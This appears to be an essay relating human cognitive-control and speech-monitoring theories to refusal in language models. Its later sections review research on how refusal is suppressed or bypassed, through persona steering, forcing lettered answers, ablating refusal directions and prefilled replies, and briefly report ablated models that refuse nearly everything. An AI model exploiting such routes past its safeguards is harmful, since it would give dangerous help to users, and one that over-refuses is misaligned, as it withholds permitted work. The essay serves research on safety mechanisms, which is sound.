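Woody and Bowers took the supervisory system in their dissociated-control theory of hypnosis from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. Researchers usually cite Norman and Shallice's 1986 chapter, but *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) had already set out the main ideas.

The basic unit in these theories is the schema, a learned routine such as braking or changing gear. Each schema has an activation, a single number for how ready it is to take control. Activation rises when a larger routine calls for the schema (driving calls for steering and braking), when the situation matches the schema's trigger conditions, and when the action serves the person's goals. A schema takes control once its activation passes a threshold. It then usually runs until it has finished, even if its activation falls.

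A schema starts when its activation passes a threshold, without a separate process choosing it. Schemas that need the same hand or mental resource inhibit each other, so a small lead in activation grows and two incompatible schemas rarely pass the threshold together. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling. A typist writing "very" can move one finger towards the "e" while another is still on the "v", but the "v" and the "r" are typed with the same finger, so their schemas compete for it.

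Routine competition between schemas is enough for most everyday actions. It tends to go wrong when a task is new or needs planning, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone has to resist a habit or temptation. In those cases, a supervisory attentional system adds activation to some schemas and takes it away from others. It can only change activation, not select a schema or carry out an action, and a strong enough trigger can override it, as when people read a colour word they are trying to ignore.

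One of the two authors decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but his attention lapsed for a moment and he ate the cake. The supervisor had been inhibiting a schema that was still active, and when the inhibition stopped, the schema's activation returned to normal and it was selected. In another example, a man went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening boots. Both actions were competent, and the theory predicts that when supervision fails, people will perform well-formed actions that they didn't want.

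Damage to the frontal lobes seems to have similar effects. Patients asked to sort cards by a new rule often keep using the old one, even when told they are wrong. They are also unusually distractible. Norman and Shallice attribute both problems to the loss of the supervisor. Without it, nothing can override a schema that is much stronger than the rest, and when several are about equal, control passes easily from one to another.

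### Conflict as a warning

Norman and Shallice list the situations that need supervision, but they don't explain how the supervisor recognises them. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that theories like this leave control as a "homunculus", a little person in the head who just knows when to step in. They proposed that the brain measures conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and increases control when conflict is high. Their measure came from the physics-inspired theory of neural networks:

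conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Responses that inhibit each other have a negative connection, so the minus sign makes conflict positive. If two responses have a connection of −1 and the pair is counted once, conflict is a₁ × a₂.

Conflict is the product of the two responses' activations. It is 0.09 when one response is at 0.9 and its rival at 0.1, and 0.25 when both are at 0.5. If only one response is active, conflict is zero, however bad that response is.

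Measuring conflict as the product of two responses' activations has a weakness, which Nozari (2020) illustrates in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* with two responses at 0.3 each. Their product is 0.09, the same as for responses at 0.9 and 0.1, even though the first pair is evenly matched and one response in the second is far more active. The difference between the activations, where a smaller value means more conflict, distinguishes the pairs because it is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. But Botvinick and colleagues wanted a measure that also rises when both responses are strongly active, and the difference doesn't capture that. When the two activations add up to 1, the measures always agree about which case has more conflict.

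Botvinick and colleagues added a conflict unit to three existing computer models without changing the models' settings. In a model of the Stroop task, conflict was highest when the word named a different color from the ink, and it rose further when they weakened the part that represented the instruction to name the ink color. If the anterior cingulate registers conflict, it should be most active on mismatched trials when control is weak. Carter and colleagues tested this in 2000 by varying how often mismatches occurred, because people concentrate harder on the ink when mismatches are common. As predicted, the cingulate responded more strongly to mismatches when they were rare.

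Conflict can also reveal a mistake after it happens. People under time pressure often respond before they have finished processing what they saw. Processing continues, so the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one begins, and conflict rises. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) developed this idea into a theory of error detection. They note that people often correct themselves immediately, even after instructions not to. On this theory, the brain can detect an error from the conflict, without comparing what the person did with what they should have done.

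However, high conflict doesn't show which response is unwanted, or whether any is. The cingulate also becomes active when people think of a verb to go with a noun, a task with many acceptable answers. That activity disappears after they practise with the same nouns.

Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, doubts that the cingulate monitors conflict. People usually suffer less interference just after a mismatched trial than just after a matching one, and conflict theorists take this as a sign that the mismatch has tightened control. Lamers and Roelofs added neutral trials and found that interference was as low after these as after mismatched trials. It was higher only after matching trials, as if people relaxed after an easy one. In other experiments, the cingulate was more active on neutral trials than on matching ones, and it responded to a cue for a matching trial before any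 conflict could occur.

Roelofs concludes that people adjust to what they expect. Nozari replies with an experiment by Jiménez and Méndez, in which participants who had seen a long run of matching trials said they expected a mismatch next, yet their performance showed that control was at its loosest. This is good evidence against conscious expectation as the cause of the adjustment, but it doesn't explain the neutral trials.

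### The race to stop

Contention scheduling and conflict monitoring mostly concern which response gets started. To study how people stop a response already under way, researchers use the stop-signal task. Participants press a button as quickly as they can when a cue, such as a shape, appears. On a minority of trials, a tone follows shortly after the cue, and they must try not to press.

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, describe the outcome as a race. The shape starts a go process, the tone starts a stop process, and whichever finishes first determines what happens. A response escapes if

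reaction time < stop-signal delay + stopping time

Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the shape and stopping takes 200 milliseconds. The stop process then finishes 450 milliseconds after the shape. A press that would have taken 430 milliseconds still happens, but one that would have taken 480 is stopped.

The race model lets researchers estimate stopping time, which they can't measure directly because a successful stop leaves no response. For example, a person's ordinary reaction times might be spread evenly from 380 to 560 milliseconds, at intervals of 20. Suppose this person fails to stop on four trials out of ten when the stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the go signal. The presses on those trials should be the four fastest, from 380 to 440 milliseconds, so the stop process must have finished at about 450, and stopping took about 200 milliseconds. The model then predicts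 that the person will always stop at a delay of 150 milliseconds and will fail on nine trials out of ten at 350. At the original delay, presses on failed trials should average 410 milliseconds, compared with 470 for presses in general, because only presses that come before the stop process finishes can occur. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (2019) still recommends that researchers learn the task through this model. Real stopping times probably vary from trial to trial, but *Stopping eyes and hands* reports that the estimates are stable under most conditions.

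The calculation assumes that the go and stop processes are independent, so the go process takes just as long whether or not a tone has sounded. Although this independence seems to point to a separate stopping mechanism, recordings from monkeys that had to cancel eye movements show that neurons that shift the gaze interact with neurons that hold it still. In *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007) set out to explain how interacting neurons could produce behaviour that looks like an independent race.

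*Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes a simulated network with one go unit and one stop unit. Activity in each builds up noisily, and the eyes move if the go unit reaches a threshold. The network matched both the behaviour and the neural recordings only if the stop unit inhibited the go unit late and very strongly. For most of the race between them, neither unit affects the other, so their finishing times look independent. The stop unit then inhibits the go unit and keeps its activity below the threshold. Most of the measured stopping time passes before this inhibition begins. A process can therefore pass a behavioural test of independence even though it acts directly on the process it stops.

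It is still unclear how that last step works. Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues proposed in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0* that stopping blocks the input to the go unit, so the unit's activation stops growing without being directly inhibited.

In *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, Ma and Yu (2016) question whether the go and stop processes are independent. They made the go stimulus harder to identify. The race model predicts that this should slow the go process, so that fewer responses escape stopping, but leave the stopping time unchanged. However, the estimated stopping time became shorter. They propose instead a single decision process that keeps updating its information about both stimuli and uses it to decide whether and when to respond. By Sternberg's test, the result counts against treating going and stopping as separate processes, at least in this task.

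In these experiments, the experimenter supplies the reason to stop. Logan and Cowan allow for an internal signal, such as an error that the person has noticed, but their model begins with the signal and does not explain how people notice the error.

### Two accounts of how speakers catch errors

Speech is the closest human parallel to refusal in a language model, because the response being stopped is made of words. Speakers also stop without any outside signal, when they break off, correct themselves, and apparently discard some mistakes before anyone hears them.

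In the 1980s the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers monitor their speech by listening to themselves, using the same comprehension system they use for other people's speech. In this "perceptual loop" theory, an outer loop takes in the sound of the speaker's voice, and an inner loop takes in words the speaker has planned but not yet pronounced. The speaker checks whether the words are correct, suit the situation and match the intended message, and stops to revise them if not.

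There is good evidence that speakers do some checking before they speak. Roelofs cites cases in which speakers interrupted themselves within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, too soon to have heard it. Lackner and Tuller found that speakers could still catch errors when noise masked their voices, and caught them faster than without the noise.

An experiment by Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt suggests that people apply comprehension to their inner speech. Participants saw pictures and judged whether each object's name contained a particular sound, without saying the name. Their speed depended on how far the sound was from the word's "uniqueness point", where the word first differs from every other word in the language. This point affects how quickly people recognise words they hear, but it made no difference to how quickly participants named the pictures aloud.

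It is less clear whether people can monitor their inner speech while talking. Wheeldon and Levelt had participants search inner speech for sounds while counting aloud. The pattern of response times stayed the same, which Roelofs takes as evidence that inner monitoring continues during speech. But counting delayed detection of the first syllable's opening sound by an average of 62 milliseconds. Nozari argues that real conversation would interfere more because it is much less repetitive than counting.

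The main alternative puts error detection inside speech production. In an early version by Laver, each stage had a small monitor that compared the stage's output with the correct target. But if the correct target is already available at that stage, it is unclear why the speaker doesn't just say it.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011) avoided the problem by using conflict to detect errors. In their computer model of picture naming, a picture of a cat activates features of meaning, such as "animal" and "meowing". These features activate the word "cat" and, less strongly, other words such as "dog", and the words activate their sounds. After eight time steps, the model selects the most active word and measures its lead over the runner-up. After eight more, it does the same for the sounds. A small lead means high conflict, and if conflict exceeds a set threshold, the model treats the response as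 a probable error. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* calls this the most elaborate of the production-based theories.

The model can detect a probable error without having the right answer. Nozari compares it to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any information about what a fire is. This fits the behavior of people with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage), who often reject a word without being able to replace it. Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz found that such rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%).

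Conflict should also allow people to catch errors without being aware of them. In three typing experiments by Nozari's group, participants were unaware of 10% to 20% of the errors they had just corrected. These results are a problem for Levelt's theory, in which people must be aware of an error to correct it. Roelofs's version relies less on deliberate listening, and Nozari argues that this makes it a different kind of theory.

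But a conflict detector will miss an error when no other word competes strongly with it. If "dog" is at 0.9 and "cat" at 0.1, the model will produce "dog" without detecting a conflict, even if the animal is a cat. Conflict also can't show that a remark is tactless or that the listener won't understand it. Nozari accepts that detecting these problems requires comprehension.

### Evidence from aphasia

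The theories make different predictions about people with aphasia. If speakers detect errors through comprehension, patients who understand speech poorly should miss more of their own mistakes. If speakers detect errors through conflict, how well a patient's production system works should matter more. This has some practical importance because patients who detect their errors tend to do better in therapy, according to *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors*.

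The classic types of aphasia seem to support the theory that speakers detect their errors through comprehension, but Nozari disputes this evidence. People with Wernicke's aphasia understand speech poorly and are less aware of their errors than people with Broca's aphasia. However, Wernicke's aphasia also severely disrupts production, giving non-words like "firple" for "cat", so conflict theory also predicts poor error detection. People with conduction aphasia understand speech well, notice their errors and try repeatedly to fix them. Nozari argues that these attempts don't prove that the speaker knows the target, since one patient said the target, "igloo", and then kept trying to correct it.

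Group studies have produced conflicting results on whether comprehension correlates with error detection. Nickels and Howard found no correlation, and neither did Nozari, Dell and Schwartz. Dean and colleagues found one in 48 patients, but their methods differed throughout from those of the other two studies.

Two patients show a double dissociation. One understood speech well but monitored his own badly. The other could not recognise familiar sounds, such as a cow mooing, but still monitored her speech well. Roelofs argues that both cases are compatible with a version of comprehension-based monitoring in which the speaker has to understand the planned word and then compare it with the intended one. The first patient may have lost the ability to compare the words, and the second may have lost the ability to process outside sounds while keeping the inner loop that checks planned words.

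This answer makes the theory harder to test. If good comprehension is neither necessary nor sufficient for good monitoring, comprehension scores can hardly refute it. Nozari's theory can be defended in a similar way, because patients may differ in how much conflict they tolerate before rejecting a word, and this could hide the expected correlation between monitoring and production. Therapy for the first patient improved his monitoring but not his naming, as one would expect if the two were separate. A stricter criterion for conflict could have had the same effect, though it should also have made him reject more correct words.

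Comparing types of error is more informative. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz estimated the strength of the connections from meanings to words and from words to sounds in 29 patients. Patients missed more of their errors of meaning when the first set of connections was weak, and more errors of sound when the second was weak. Neither strength predicted detection of the other kind of error. Later studies found the expected link between production and the detection of word errors in 62 children and in 20 bilinguals speaking their second language.

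Roelofs objects that the patients had already said the wrong word aloud when they rejected it, so they may have detected the mistake by hearing it. Nozari replies that a listener receives only the finished word, so hearing can't explain why detection of each kind of error depends on a different stage of production. This pattern is indeed hard to explain if all monitoring works through comprehension. But the evidence is a correlation based on estimated connection strengths, and nobody has experimentally weakened one set of connections to see which errors a speaker then misses.

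### Intercepting taboo words

A speaker who says "dog" for "cat" has failed to say what they meant. A taboo word may be the word the speaker meant, well formed and easy to say, but unacceptable in company. Researchers can therefore use taboo words to test more directly whether people form an unacceptable response and then stop themselves from saying it.

Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) used a procedure that makes people swap the first sounds of two words. Participants silently read several word pairs with the same pattern of opening sounds, and then have to say a pair that reverses the pattern. They sometimes say "bad mack" instead of "mad back", for example. Some pairs, such as "hit shed", would produce an obscenity if the speaker swapped the first sounds.

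Participants made fewer swaps when the result would have been obscene, but their galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal, was larger for those pairs. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) say the larger response accompanied the suppressed words, and take it to show that the words were present in inner speech before the speaker edited them out. The reaction would be hard to explain if the taboo words had never become active.

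Severens and colleagues looked for the same process in the brain. In a 2011 experiment, they recorded electrical activity while people tried to say word pairs that could turn into taboo or neutral phrases. The recordings differed between the two kinds of pair even when people said the words correctly. In a brain-scanning experiment published the following year, holding back taboo slips activated the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area that earlier studies had linked to stopping on an external signal. The researchers concluded that people internalise social rules, which then act like a stop signal. Activity in this area can't prove that on its own, because the area also responds in tasks that involve no stopping.

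These experiments show that an unacceptable word can affect speakers who don't say it, but not how completely the word had formed. A partly activated obscenity might cause arousal and then lose the competition before it was ready to say. Participants also read the pairs, so some of the reaction could have come from noticing the possible obscenity on the screen. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* raises the same concern about an earlier experiment with this procedure, which found that slips produce real words more often than non-words. Researchers explain that tendency either by editing before speech or by feedback from sounds to words within production.

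The taboo effect is still hard to explain by conflict alone. "Hit shed" and "mad back" can produce equally close contests between the right sounds and the swapped ones, because the amount of conflict doesn't depend on whether a word is obscene. Something must respond to what the word means. It could be Levelt's inner listener or a learned bias within production that suppresses taboo words whenever they become active. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the bias would lower the word's activation without anything having to inspect the finished phrase.

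### A monitor outside production or a signal from within it

Both sides agree that people can catch their own mistakes by listening to themselves speak, but they disagree about how people catch mistakes before speaking. Levelt and Roelofs think it is simplest to assume that the comprehension system does this too, since speakers already have one. Nozari thinks that no single mechanism could monitor everything from loudness to tact, and that conflict is better suited to monitoring word choice.

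A monitor that works by comparison needs a planned version and an independent version to compare it with, so much of the argument depends on whether the brain has both. This is plausible for speech sounds, because there is some evidence that the brain represents them separately for hearing and speaking. Nozari knows of no evidence that it does the same for words. Roelofs's model avoids the need for two sets of words by sending the planned sounds through comprehension and checking whether the resulting word fits the intended concept. Nozari considers this route slow and unnecessary, given the evidence that sounds already feed back to words within production.

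The warning may also come from a different process than the one that acts on it. In Botvinick and colleagues' account, competition between responses produces a signal, and a control system then changes that competition. Nozari likewise proposes that frontal areas receive the conflict signal and direct control to the part of production that needs it. A speaker could therefore have a separate system for stopping words without having one for judging them.

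The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about the effects of damage. If an outside monitor fails, the speaker should still produce words as well as before but stop catching the bad ones. If the warning comes from production, weakening the connections that produce words will also make the warning less reliable, because correct and incorrect words will then produce similar amounts of conflict.

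## What does each theory predict about refusal in a language model?

Applying theories of human control to refusal requires matching parts of the theory to parts of a language model. The hardest part to match is Norman and Shallice's supervisor, the system that intervenes when learned routines would do the wrong thing. A theorist can assume that the language model has no supervisor or identify the supervisor with whatever makes the model refuse, and this choice changes what the theory predicts when refusal fails.

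### Does the model have a supervisor?

*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) compares language models with hypnotised people. It describes a model as contention scheduling with no supervisor of its own, and the user's prompt as a temporary supervisor from outside. It places the scheduling in attention, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens, because different parts of the text compete there for influence. Asking a model to reason step by step makes it simulate a supervisor, since the written steps serve as a plan and as a check on what comes next.

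The alternative puts the supervisor inside the model. Safety training would then create a monitor that detects harmful requests and inhibits text generation. A misleading context would act like a hypnotic suggestion, suppressing the monitor while generation continues.

These mappings can't both be right, because one says the model has an internal monitor that can be suppressed and the other says it has no such monitor. If there is no monitor, a context that defeats refusal must work by strengthening some other reply or by supplying different supervision from outside. If there is one, the same context should weaken it and leave the model writing as competently as before.

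Riva and colleagues are less firm later in the same paper. They accept that models have some capacity to monitor themselves, and describe the problem as "less a complete architectural absence" than a lack of reliable self-evaluation. They also say that a large model with extensive safety training is less "suggestible" than a small one. Some of that resistance must come from the weights, so the prompt can't be the only source of supervision. It is still disputed whether the model's unreliable self-evaluation plays any part in refusal.

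The comparison between attention and contention scheduling is also loose. Contention scheduling picks one winner, whereas attention blends all the tokens, even though giving more weight to one leaves less for the others. Choosing the next token is a closer match to contention scheduling. Riva and colleagues also assume that hypnosis weakens the supervisor. This version of dissociated control has the most trouble explaining why hypnotised people can suppress strong habits.

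### Four accounts of the refusal signal

The separate-monitor account most resembles Levelt's theory of speech, in which speakers use their comprehension system to check planned words before saying them. If that check weakens, the original dissociated-control theory predicts that the habitual response should run by itself, which for a language model means answering the question. In the later version, monitoring still works but no longer affects control. The equivalent in a language model would be that it still represents the harm but writes the harmful reply anyway.

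Some recent evidence points to a check of this kind. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from earlier in training. Refusal in this model depends on a "gate" that forms mostly after pretraining. Removing the gate ended refusal and left moral judgement almost unchanged. If the gate is a monitor, it is a narrow one, because it responds to a simple signal of harm and makes little use of the broader moral knowledge with which the model judges right and wrong.

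The competition account applies contention scheduling to text. Harmful requests strengthen an apology, while other features of the text strengthen a competing answer. Nozari's theory of speech errors is similar in that it requires no monitor outside production. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that when a hazardous question comes with lettered options, the model settles on a letter before refusal can build up. Removing the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that promote the letters partly restores refusal, as the competition account predicts.

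On the role account, a model refuses because the character it is playing would refuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Spanos explained hypnosis similarly, as people acting on their understanding of what a hypnotised person does. Orne and Evans's participants likewise reached for the snake because of how they understood the situation, and showed no sign of having lost their judgement of danger.

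The role account is often vague about how a role affects refusal. The character might determine whether the model starts to refuse, or whether a refusal already under way appears in the output. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* supports the second possibility. Steering two models toward a compliant persona suppressed refusal, although the persona direction was far from the reverse of the refusal direction (their cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would give −1). The steering therefore did more than subtract the refusal signal. But if the persona suppresses a refusal that the model has already computed, a separate monitor could still have computed it.

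Finally, the refusal signal may reflect the decision to refuse without causing it. In the experiments on taboo slips of the tongue, people's skin response rose when they held back an obscenity, but the skin response didn't cause them to hold it back. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) raises this possibility for classifiers that read harm from activations. The classifiers that caught more harmful requests were detecting an early copy of the model's own decision, so they could not check that decision independently.

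The direction Arditi and colleagues found can't be a pure read-out, because removing it changes what the model does. But a signal can affect behaviour when a researcher changes it by a large amount and still have little effect on whether the model normally refuses. It could also cause refusal in one situation and be a read-out in another. So even if removing a signal changes behaviour, the signal may still be a poor guide to why refusal failed after a particular prompt.

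### What would count against each account?

| Prediction | Accounts that make it | Result that would count against it | Does it distinguish the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition survives the loss of refusal | All of them, unless the intervention destroys a monitor's judgement along with its power to block | The model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, whether by probe or by direct question | No |
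| One component can be found whose loss removes refusal alone | Separate-monitor | Whatever ends refusal also alters unrelated choices or damages the writing | Partly: it would rule out a pure read-out, but competition can produce the same pattern |
| Harmful output rises in step with the drop in the refusal signal | Separate-monitor, if the unchecked writer would give real help | The signal falls sharply, but a model able to give harmful help rarely does | Yes, given independent evidence of what the unchecked writer would do |
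| Refusal succeeds only if it wins before the reply is committed | Competition | The model often refuses after it has measurably committed itself to helping | Yes, between competition and a monitor that keeps checking |
| Refusal changes with the role played | Role; the others allow it | Refusal stays the same across roles that clearly change other behaviour | Weakly |

Every account can explain why a model might still recognise harm when it doesn't refuse, although this is cited as evidence for a separate monitor. If possible responses compete, recognising harm is one of the factors that make an apology more likely, and it can persist when the model produces a different response. If the model is playing a character, that character can recognise harm and not care. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that detecting harm and writing a refusal involve different directions in different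 layers of a multilingual model. A monitor would need this separation, but it would also be expected in any system that reads a request before answering it.

Asking a model directly whether a request is harmful may not show whether it can recognize harm, because the model may refuse to answer. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that support harmful answers, some models refused nearly everything that mentioned harm, including questions about whether a request was harmful. The researchers had to supply a neutral opening for the answer to find out what these models could still detect. A low score on a direct question can therefore reflect excessive refusal rather than a failure to recognize harm, so it needs checking against a probe.

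Finding a component whose removal eliminates only refusal would support the separate-monitor account. But that would be only half of a double dissociation, and Plaut's reading network shows that a single system can produce even a complete one.

The link between the signal and harmful output is the most informative test, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a hypothetical model has three possible replies to a harmful request, with a strength of 4 for refusing, 2 for a vague answer and 1 for real help. Language models turn token scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The same calculation here gives 84% refusals, 11% vague answers and 4% real help. If an intervention lowers the strength of refusal to 0, the model gives 9% refusals, 67% vague answers and 24% real help. Refusal falls by 75 percentage points, but harmful help rises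 by only 20, because most of the lost refusals become vague answers.

If a monitor blocks 84% of the replies of a writer that always gives real help, weakening it until it blocks only 9% raises harmful help from 16% to 91%. The competition account gives different figures, but a monitor would match them exactly if its writer were vague 73% of the time when nothing blocked it. Less harmful output than expected therefore counts against a separate monitor only if there is other evidence that the writer could and would have helped.

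*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* offers some evidence that models could answer questions they refuse. On multiple-choice questions, the two models it studied chose the right option about equally often whether they usually refused the open form of the question or never did. They evidently had much of the relevant knowledge, though picking a letter is far easier than writing a usable set of instructions. A better test would be to lower the refusal signal and see whether replies that were never blocked change. If the signal comes from a separate monitor, those replies should stay the same, but if refusing competes with answering during generation, their content or quality may change too.

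Whether refusal has to overtake compliance early depends on when the choice between them becomes fixed. A monitor that reads only the request would also act early, so this prediction mainly helps distinguish generation from monitors that keep checking the reply. In an ordinary chat model, the first few words are a natural place to look for that choice, but this doesn't work for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that in a reasoning model's last layers, openings such as "Okay" rose to the top of its predictions and refusal openings sank, even on requests that it went on to refuse.

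The agreeable opening apparently starts the reasoning without determining the answer. Similarly, Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, could move it into or out of a refusal. This looks like the self-made supervisor that Riva and colleagues describe. A defender of competition can reply that these models commit later, after the reasoning. That is reasonable, but the test needs a sign of commitment other than the outcome. If "committed" just means "past the point where refusal still happens", no result could count against the prediction.

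There is plenty of evidence that roles affect refusal, but it is hard to interpret. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of simulated psychology experiments, found that assigning either of two personas sharply reduced refusal. The paper also notes that nobody yet knows whether the personas' traits caused the drop or whether any assigned identity, even a bare name, would have the same effect. On the competition account, a role can strengthen one of the competing replies, but a monitor might also take the role into account.

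In *Persistent Personas* (2025), models with an assigned persona were more likely at the start of a conversation to follow harmful requests than models without one, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they handled harmful requests more like models without a persona. If the persona had only weakened a monitor, the models should have refused both kinds of request less often. The pattern fits a model playing a character with its own standards, but it also fits a persona that makes a monitor less accurate, which would lead to more mistakes of both kinds.

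### Why cold control is hardest to transfer

Cold control theory is missing from the table because it makes no clear prediction about refusal. According to the theory, a hypnotised person lacks only the accurate thought "I am intending this". This doesn't tell us whether a model's refusal signal will drop, or what the model will write if it does. The theory does predict a mismatch between what a system intends and what it represents itself as intending. To look for this mismatch in a model, researchers need separate proxies for an intention and for awareness of that intention.

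The closest experiments use words that someone else has put into a model's reply. Developers can write the start of a reply and let the model continue it, which is called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the model's answer with a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and it usually answered that it was an accident.

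The model could have inferred that it hadn't chosen "bread" by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word made no sense there. To test this, Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the text before the inserted word. The model then tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for choosing it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the word less often when the added concept matched it than when the concept was unrelated. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. Some models therefore seem to use a record of what they had been about to write. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

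In one respect this is the reverse of hypnosis, since a hypnotised person disowns an action that was their own, whereas these models claimed a word that wasn't theirs. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, produced a closer parallel in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model open requests, such as to think of a food, and let it choose the topic. They then replaced the information it had stored while reading the request with information from a request for a specific topic, such as haggis. In all eight subject areas, the model could be made to report that its own answer had been prefilled. When they instead made the stored topic match text that really had been inserted, the probability that the model detected the insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of five areas, and to 0.16 in the fifth.

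These experiments show that a model's report of what it intended can differ from what produced its words. Cold control requires this mismatch, but it also requires that the person lack an accurate thought about their intention while acting. In the Llama experiments, the replacement worked even after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict, so the model apparently compares its answer with the stored topic only when asked. If it isn't continuously aware of intending during ordinary writing, a hypnosis-like state has no such awareness to remove.

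Researchers also don't know how much these reports involve a representation of the model's own state. Lindsey says the experiments don't show one directly, and a simple check of whether a word matches an earlier prediction could explain the result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models can detect tampering with their activations without reliably identifying the concept added. Being aware of an intention requires knowing what the intention is, so noticing that something is odd isn't enough.

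Researchers also can't use a model's disowning of text as a measure of refusal. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 noticed inserted text and whether it turned away from the position that the text took. The two did not match in 32% to 40% of trials, depending on the insertion method. The model sometimes continued text that it identified as foreign and sometimes abandoned text that it took to be its own. The tests used harmless preferences, such as independent games versus blockbusters, so that ordinary refusals would not confuse the results.

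### Where the analogy gives out

Psychologists identify a hypnotic response by the feeling that it happened by itself, and nobody knows of anything similar in a language model. Riva and colleagues state flatly that models have no inner world, while Lindsey's experiments leave open whether they have subjective experience. Either way, a model's statement that it didn't mean to write something is weak evidence of a feeling, because its training text is full of people saying such things. Theories that mainly explain the feeling, such as cold control, therefore have little to explain in a model, while theories about how one response beats another have much more.

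Training is also a poor match for human development. People acquire habits and the ability to override them together, over years, and a speaker who catches a slip usually does so to get their own message across. A model learns to refuse late in training, from examples and ratings a developer chose. Its reports about itself have a similar origin. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that the ability to detect tampering comes largely from post-training and is strongest when the model plays the Assistant. The same training may therefore have shaped the refusal, the character who refuses and that character's account of why, which would make them harder to vary separately than their human counterparts.

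The word "suppression" is ambiguous. In Norman and Shallice's theory, the supervisor suppresses an unwanted habit, whereas in research on refusal, the thing suppressed is usually the safeguard. The word also covers several operations. Ablation deletes part of the activations, persona steering adds something to them, and an answer format can keep a refusal from forming without removing anything. A prompt might damage the harm representation or leave it intact and disrupt only its use, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* notes that these failures call for opposite repairs. A damaged representation requires more or better safety training data, while an intact but unused one requires restoring its connection to the model's behavior.

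## Does a model recognise harm separately from refusing?

Researchers must measure recognition of harm separately from refusal to tell whether a model's representation of harm is damaged or just unused. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones doesn't separate them, because models usually refuse the first and answer the second. A model's mistakes are more useful. When it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, researchers can check whether its activations vary with the harmfulness of the request or with whether the model refuses.

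### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built their study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, around these mistakes. They measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few markers to show that it is the model's turn. In the LessWrong version of the paper, they say they suspected that refusal forms at these markers because models refused far fewer harmful requests without them.

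The researchers examined the model's activations at the end of the request and at the end of the full prompt, a few tokens later. At each position, they located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it answered and the harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, both kinds of mistake were closer to the cluster that matched the harmfulness of the request. At the end of the prompt, both were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response, whether that was an answer or a refusal.

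Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 this direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. But steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things.

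Zhao and colleagues tested recognising harm separately from refusing by using a task in which the two call for different words. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about baking a cake, a model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers inferred that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers the words of a refusal.

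The same test with harmful requests weakens this inference. A model normally answers "Certainly" to these, and Zhao and colleagues got a "No" by reversing the harmfulness direction. But they also got a "No" by adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction probably makes "No" more likely whatever the question is, since it would be odd for it to make a dangerous request look safe. If so, it would have produced "No" for the cake even if it had made the cake seem harmful, so the test with harmless requests can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same.

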